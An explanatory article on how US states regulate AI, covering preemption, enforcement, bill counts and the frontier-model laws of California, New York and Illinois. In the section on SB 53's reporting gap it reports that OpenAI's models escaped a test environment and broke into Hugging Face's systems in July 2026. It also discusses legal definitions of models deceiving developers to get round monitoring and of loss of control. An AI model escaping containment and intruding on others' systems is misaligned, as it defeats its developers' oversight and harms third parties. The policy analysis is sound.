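# Why US States Differ in Their AI and Technology Laws

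## How states make technology law and what they can demand of AI providers

Most American law written specifically for artificial intelligence comes from the states. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, only narrow ones such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the subject's consent. State laws differ so widely that a provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system or offers it to users, can owe the public almost nothing in one state and regular safety reports in another. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), a law firm's survey of the year's sessions, warns companies that operate nationally to plan for 50 regulatory frameworks.

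### State power and its federal limits

States can regulate AI without permission from Congress because they hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general power to govern that extends to public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, such as regulating commerce between states. But when Congress acts validly, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the forms it takes.

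Express preemption occurs when the text of a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on the content and format of fare advertising.

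Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. Arizona made it a state crime for noncitizens to fail to carry registration papers that federal law already required them to carry. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that this law was preempted, even though it matched the federal requirement, because Congress had occupied the whole field of alien registration.

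Conflict preemption arises when nobody can obey both the state and the federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), an earlier edition of the same primer, gives the example of *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), in which an injured driver sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Federal rules at the time deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraint systems, and the Court held that a lawsuit penalizing one of the permitted choices would frustrate that plan. The Court found the claim preempted even though the federal statute's preemption clause did not cover it, so an express clause does not rule out implied preemption.

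Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so no clause expressly displaces state AI laws as a class, no federal scheme fills the field, and there is little federal law for state laws to conflict with. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace laws made under the police power, although Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. If Congress does legislate, the effect on state laws will depend heavily on the wording of any preemption clause. A clause reaching state laws "related to" AI would displace a wide range of them, while one limited to subjects "covered" by federal rules would displace a state law only where those rules substantially took over its subject. A long and detailed federal statute with no such clause might displace little state law, because the Court has refused to infer field preemption from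 comprehensiveness alone.

Without a federal statute, the president cannot override state AI laws. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, a federal policy preference does not displace state law unless Congress acts or at least authorizes the action. The executive order of December 2025, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, therefore voided none of them by itself.

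### Four kinds of duty

State AI laws impose duties that vary widely in how demanding they are. One useful way to rank these duties is by how much each one affects a company's dealings with its users.

The lightest duty is to disclose something to users. Maine's LD 1727, passed in 2025, bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person, unless they clearly disclose that it is not one. The company only has to add a notice, and doesn't have to collect information or submit anything for official review.

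States can also require a company to report to them on its own systems. California's SB 53, for instance, requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of certain risk assessments. This is the milder form of reporting mandate, a term that covers any duty to send information to a public body. The company may have to record and disclose information it would rather keep private, but it doesn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

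A monitoring mandate requires a provider to examine what its users say or who they are. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) describes the law as requiring providers to recognize signs that a user may be having suicidal thoughts and direct that person to help. A provider can hardly do that without scanning everyone's messages, including those of the great majority who are in no danger. Age-check requirements are also monitoring mandates. Texas's HB 581 imposes one on websites with public tools for generating sexual material harmful to minors.

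The most intrusive duty is to report users to the authorities, because the company discloses information about an identifiable person, who may then face an investigation. A federal law that predates chatbots already requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their systems to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police. A state law requiring an AI company to tell the police about a user's violent threats would extend the reporting duty from illegal images to conversation.

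In this comparison of the states, a broad mandate is a law that covers general-purpose services, not just one sector or use, and requires either continuing monitoring of users or reports to a public body. Maine's disclosure rule applies to nearly any business with a chatbot, but it requires neither monitoring nor reports. The Texas age check doesn't qualify because it applies to only one kind of tool. SB 53 meets both conditions. SB 243 exempts customer service bots, video game bots and voice assistants, and whether it is a broad mandate depends on how far its definition of a companion chatbot extends to general assistants that people also confide in.

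The ranking measures how intrusive a law is, not how much it costs companies. Illinois's HB 1806 reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars them from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. These limits are probably worse for a company selling an AI therapist than any reporting duty, but the law is narrow and involves no surveillance.

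### Enforcement, and reach beyond the state

The same duty can affect AI providers very differently depending on who may enforce it. Many statutes leave enforcement to the state attorney general, who can investigate and sue on the public's behalf. Colorado's SB 189, signed in May 2026, lets only the attorney general enforce it. Even without an AI statute, attorneys general can sue under general laws such as those on consumer protection. In other cases, an agency that already supervises an industry or profession also regulates its use of AI. New Mexico's HB 178, for example, directs the state's board of nursing to write standards for the use of AI in nursing.

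A private right of action lets injured people file their own lawsuits. Oregon's chatbot law, SB 1546, includes one. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that this right invites bad-faith claims against small companies. The law firm Orrick's newsletter, *AI Law Center* (2026), lists statutory damages and possible class actions among the risks of the new chatbot laws. The law sets the amount of statutory damages, so plaintiffs don't have to prove how much they lost, and a class action can multiply that amount by the number of users affected.

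Some laws give companies a right to cure. The enforcer must first notify the company of the violation and allow it a set period, often 30 or 60 days, to fix it. A company that does so in time avoids the penalty. This works fairly well for a missing notice on a website, but it helps less when a chatbot has already harmed a user.

A state's law usually applies to companies that serve its residents, wherever those companies have their offices. An AI provider in Texas with users in California therefore has to follow California's rules for at least those users. It could run a separate version for each state or withdraw from the strict ones, but Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* points out that some markets are too large to give up and others are impossible to separate by location. It is often cheaper to apply the strictest rule everywhere. California state senator Steve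 Padilla, who introduced SB 243, told Tulfo and Liu that the state can set standards that affect the rest of the country. Some companies accept this, including OpenAI, which endorsed Illinois's bill on advanced AI models and, Engine reports, described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the national standard in practice.

Opponents of such laws argue that the Constitution forbids this kind of reach. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, traces to Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Courts read that grant of power as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. The doctrine chiefly stops states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state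 ones, but courts can also use it to strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court took a restrained view of the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate commerce. It upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in overly cramped conditions, even though farms in other states supplied nearly all of California's pork. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that regulating AI affects interstate commerce and speech far more than regulating older goods such as pork did. The argument about speech looks stronger than the one about commerce. A chatbot law that treats local and outside companies alike is fairly similar to the pork law, and *Ross* makes it hard to win a challenge to such a law based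 only on its effects in other states.

### Counting the bills and the laws

The most widely quoted totals come from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Only 28 of the 144 new laws place specific mandates on private developers (who build AI systems) or deployers (who use them in their business), about one for every 43 bills introduced. Of the rest, 67 deal with deepfakes, mostly by restricting what people may make or distribute, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 contain no mandate.

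Other trackers report quite different totals. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the count kept by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which lists data center laws separately. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives round numbers for 2025. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (IAPP, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) count of private-sector bills, and *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) uses even narrower criteria.

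| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | Anything AI-related | 1,208 | 144 |
| Brennen | 2025 | AI laws, without 37 on data centers | not given | 159, in 46 states |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | AI-related bills | more than 1,000 | roughly 100, in 38 states |
| IAPP, from NCSL | 2025 | Private-sector bills | 589 | not given |
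| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | Bills affecting private AI development or use | 210, in 42 states | 20 (some awaiting signature) |
| Engine | 2026, to midyear | AI-related bills | more than 1,500, in 45 states | not given |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | AI laws, without 28 on data centers | not given | 109, in 29 states |

Counts of state AI laws differ mostly because of what counts as AI. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) covers study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. New York often introduces the same text in both chambers, and MultiState counts the pair as two bills introduced but one law enacted, which understates how often bills pass. Counts also depend on dates. MultiState's 2025 total rose from 136 laws in November to 144 by the end of the year, and two Virginia laws on the list were signed in 2024 because of the way that state's sessions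 run.

Legislative calendars also make it hard to compare 2025 with 2026. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas did not meet in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Twenty-nine states had enacted an AI law by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have held some states back, but the four legislatures that did not meet could account for up to four of the ten-state drop. The midyear figure also excludes the autumn, when California's governor usually signs or vetoes most of the year's bills.

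Counts differ most for chatbot bills. Using NCSL's database, Tulfo and Liu report 464 bills on chatbot safeguards or the use of AI in health care, introduced since 2025 in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100, but it covers only chatbot bills from a single year.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, cited some 1,200 bills as evidence that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) answered that few such bills pass, and MultiState's November breakdown found that 81% of the AI bills enacted in 2025 placed no mandate on private developers or deployers. The 28 laws are a much better guide to what companies have to do than the 1,208 bills.

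Broad mandates are rare even among laws that bind AI companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states, California, New York and Illinois, with safety and incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Colorado passed a wide-ranging law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it with a lighter one before the original took effect. Companion chatbot rules are much more common. Brennen counts 14 states that enacted such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most other states have regulated only disclosure, deepfakes, or a single profession or industry. The reasons for this narrower approach are disputed, and party is at best a partial explanation. Party seems to have more to do with the kind of AI law a state passes than with whether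 it passes one. By July 2026, 61% of the states that Republicans fully control and 69% of those that Democrats fully control had enacted at least one AI law that year, but all three states with frontier laws are Democratic.

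## California: safety reports from the largest AI developers

California passed the first of the three state laws on frontier developers on its second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 with broad support. According to an article in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, it would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The audits would have taken place every year starting in 2026, according to the bill's official summary, which the tracking service LegiPlex reproduces. The attorney general could have demanded the unredacted results.

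Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that a bill aimed only at the most advanced models could give the public "a false sense of security" (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). He also thought the bill treated those models too sweepingly. Politics probably mattered too, since eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening in the debate over a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law Newsom signed a year later also covers only the most advanced models, despite his earlier objection to that limit.

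After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies would check their disclosures. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put this into law. The state senate passed it 37–0, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

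SB 53 drops SB 1047's audits and its shutdown requirement altogether. In place of liability for catastrophic harm, it has fines for companies that fail to publish, report or follow their own safety plans. The bill also shrank during 2025 as legislators tried to satisfy its opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the result "very light-touch" and lists the cuts, including these:

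| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
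| Reportable incidents | Some categories required no actual harm | Some of those categories now require it |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, while two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet wanted further changes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, which fits the committee's explanation. The advocacy group ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

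### Which companies and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

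Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue. An independent startup with little revenue does not count as large even if its model is huge, and the law requires much less of it.

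Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages one user's suicide, which California addresses separately in SB 243.

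### What developers must publish and report

Every large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The statute sets no standard for any of this, so a company could write that it rarely uses outside evaluators and still comply. But a company that breaks its own framework violates the statute.

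Companies must review their frameworks every year. When they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. The law doesn't stop a company from weakening its commitments, as long as it publicly explains why.

The second published document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly publish with a new model, so a company that already publishes a thorough one has fairly little to add. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details,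 but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Companies often use powerful models internally before releasing them. The statute therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must do so every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

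Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

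SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing the group. "Illusion" seems too strong, since California's general whistleblower law still covers everyone else. But that law protects people who report violations of law, so it may not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal.

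Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and reach at most $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

The public will see little of what the state receives, because California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports, summaries of internal risk, or reports from covered employees. State officials may share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies, or the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized,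 aggregated information about incidents.

SB 53 also allows the state to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules, even if they don't require reports to California, but breaking them also violates SB 53. The developer would still have to meet SB 53's requirements for a framework and transparency reports. As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026).

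### A model below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 can still apply to Anthropic because the statute separates the status of a company from the status of each model.

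A company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training one frontier model, and nothing in the definition makes that status expire. Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all", so at least one Claude model may have crossed the line. If one has, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million, and releasing smaller models afterwards does not change that.

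The individual models are another matter. Suppose that a large frontier developer releases one model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Its duties differ as follows:

| Duty | Model at 8 × 10^25 | Model at 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Need not cover it | Must cover it |
| Transparency report at release | Not required | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Not required | Required |
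| Report of a critical safety incident | Encouraged | Required |
| Protection for covered employees who warn of catastrophic risk | Applies | Applies |

The last row is the same for both models because the whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models generally, while the reporting duties refer to frontier models.

Later training could still push the smaller model over the threshold. Another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. Whether a particular Claude model is below the threshold therefore depends on whether Kaplan's figure includes all such later training. If a small model learns from text generated by a larger one, the statute doesn't specify whether the larger model's computing counts toward the small model's total.

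Kaplan's figures suggest that the 10^26 threshold has become a poor proxy for capability. If developers can advance the frontier with less computing, SB 53 will require fewer reports about the models it was meant to cover. Companies may keep publishing system cards for those models, but the law wouldn't require them to. The legislature partly foresaw this and told the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions annually, starting by January 1, 2027. But the department can't change the threshold itself, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust coverage by regulation and didn't replace it with anything as quick. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a favorable assessment from the libertarian Reason Foundation, also argues that the law's value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" current.

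### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models for other developers. Pho reports that the state didn't consider the event serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

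Officials could reach that conclusion from the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term refers to risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The remaining category requires no injury and comes closest to what happened. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company without deceiving its own developer, and officials could also doubt that the other conditions were met.

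This gap stems partly from the 2025 amendments, which limited certain categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier draft might have covered the break-in, depending on its exact wording. Wiener complains, according to Pho, that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's audits might have exposed weak containment before July, but because they were annual, they could easily have missed it. A broader duty to report incidents would have been a more direct remedy.

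In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

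OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could defeat another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That includes the Hugging Face break-in, and the definition sensibly doesn't require that harm actually occur. But it would apparently exclude a case in which a model escaped its controls and stayed inside the developer's own network. The emphasis on unreleased models also addresses only part of the problem. SB 53's incident reports already have to state whether a developer was using the model internally, so public release was never a condition. OpenAI's change would help with a model still in training, which may not yet have used 10^26 operations. For a finished model under test, the bigger obstacle to reporting is the requirement of injury or catastrophic harm.

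The narrow reporting rule didn't prevent the state from investigating. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). But OpenAI had already made the event public before the inquiry began, and an incident rule matters most when a company would prefer to stay quiet.

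### New laws and proposals in late 2026

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that his office describes as building a system of outside review. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Based on his office's description, neither bill expands the list of incidents that companies must report.

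On September 18 Newsom issued the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish application rules for verification organizations. It also told the agency to study four changes to state law and report back by November 16:

- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, to carry out regular audits
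- having the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had rejected a kill switch two years before. In the order, Newsom could only ask for advice on these changes, since a governor can't amend a statute by executive order.

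The agency's recommendations go further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. Officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals bring back much of SB 1047, and standards for every company would address Newsom's earlier objection that the bill dealt only with the most advanced models.

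As of that announcement, the wider reporting rules were still a recommendation, so a second break-in like the one in July might not have to be reported either. Any bill will need the next governor's support. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

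### Does the law collect enough?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defense of California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. The report treats SB 53 as a starting point, meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have since adopted similar frameworks.

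Ziosi and colleagues find that much depends on California's early decisions in implementing the law. The state must decide which companies the law should cover, how much detail a safety framework needs, and how officials should sort incident information so that urgent cases get attention. They also say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The report is sympathetic, but the gaps it identifies are substantial. Its contributors know the subject firsthand, and not all are disinterested. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

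Critics of SB 53 focus on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a fair reading of the statute. A company must say how far it used outside evaluators, but it needn't use any, and no official inspects its laboratory. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. This criticism is weaker because the principles include matters SB 53 barely tries to address, such as data stewardship. California has a separate law, AB 2013, on documenting training data.

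Supporters of starting with transparency also have a practical argument. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, observes that the strictest state proposals for frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit that pattern. But the pattern is evidence of what could pass in 2024 and 2025, and little evidence of what works. Political limits can also change quickly, as Newsom's reversal on the kill switch suggests. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) make the more durable argument that transparency can produce the evidence that later rules need.

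That case is persuasive only if the evidence arrives. In the law's first year, models escaped a test and broke into another company, and SB 53 required no report. The critics are right about this gap, which looks fairly easy to close. Legislators could extend the definition of a reportable incident to serious losses of control that injure nobody, without adopting audits or a kill switch. The case for compulsory audits is harder to judge. Nobody has shown that companies routinely break their published frameworks, but a law with so little verification would be unlikely to reveal it if they did. The first yearly account of reported incidents, due from January 2027, may not help much, because it will omit any event that companies had no duty to report and chose not to disclose.

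## New York and Illinois: faster reports and outside audits

New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53, which doesn't make any level of danger unlawful. New York's bill would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

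Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York governors often sign bills they don't fully accept in exchange for agreed changes, called chapter amendments, which legislators pass in the next session. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the whole article of law that Hochul had signed.

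The new article does not ban deploying dangerous models. It now defines large developers by revenue rather than computing power, which narrows the group with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the 2025 bill, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. They will now report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, still within 72 hours. Some descriptions of the law are out of date. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York thresholds of 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, but the final text contains neither.

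Hochul called the result a "strong and sensible standard" when she signed it, CIO Dive reports. She probably preferred California's text for practical reasons. The two laws cover nearly the same companies, and Morrison Foerster expects the closer match to ease compliance for those operating in both states. Federal pressure may also have influenced her. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) notes that President Trump's executive order of the same month singled out disclosure requirements for scrutiny. A law that matches another state's is harder to attack as an extra burden on national companies. New York dropped the one provision that could have kept a model off the market but retained the faster reporting.

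### What New York requires from 2027

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this territorial limit with SB 53, whose drafters meant it to reach beyond California. The limit will hardly matter for a popular released model, which will have users in New York, but it could matter for an unreleased model that a company uses only in its San Francisco offices.

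The rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use follow SB 53. Companies send the summaries to the new office. A company that wants a different schedule for them needs the office's agreement, while California requires only written notice.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for incidents that put people in imminent danger.

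New York also has a registration system, which California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Registered companies share the cost of running the office. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

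The office can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as follow-up information after an incident. It could ask for much more information without a new bill, but it can't change the computing threshold, which is in the statute.

Only New York's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident as required, or violate their own frameworks. The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, so they must rely on other laws.

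### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law repeats the other two laws' definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. It combines New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and penalties with whistleblower protections like California's. Incident reports go to two offices, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law also reserves regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't add its own rules.

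The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but it doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework until January 1, 2028. The delay will make little difference, since California already requires a framework and New York will from 2027.

Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent third party to conduct it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

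The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit is narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering the act's obligations generally. An auditor could still come across a missed incident, because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must follow it.

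The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. The resulting report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for fixing it
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority
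- the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed and the people involved
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both state offices. The offices can ask for access, but the company may also withhold the redacted material from them to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The statute sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

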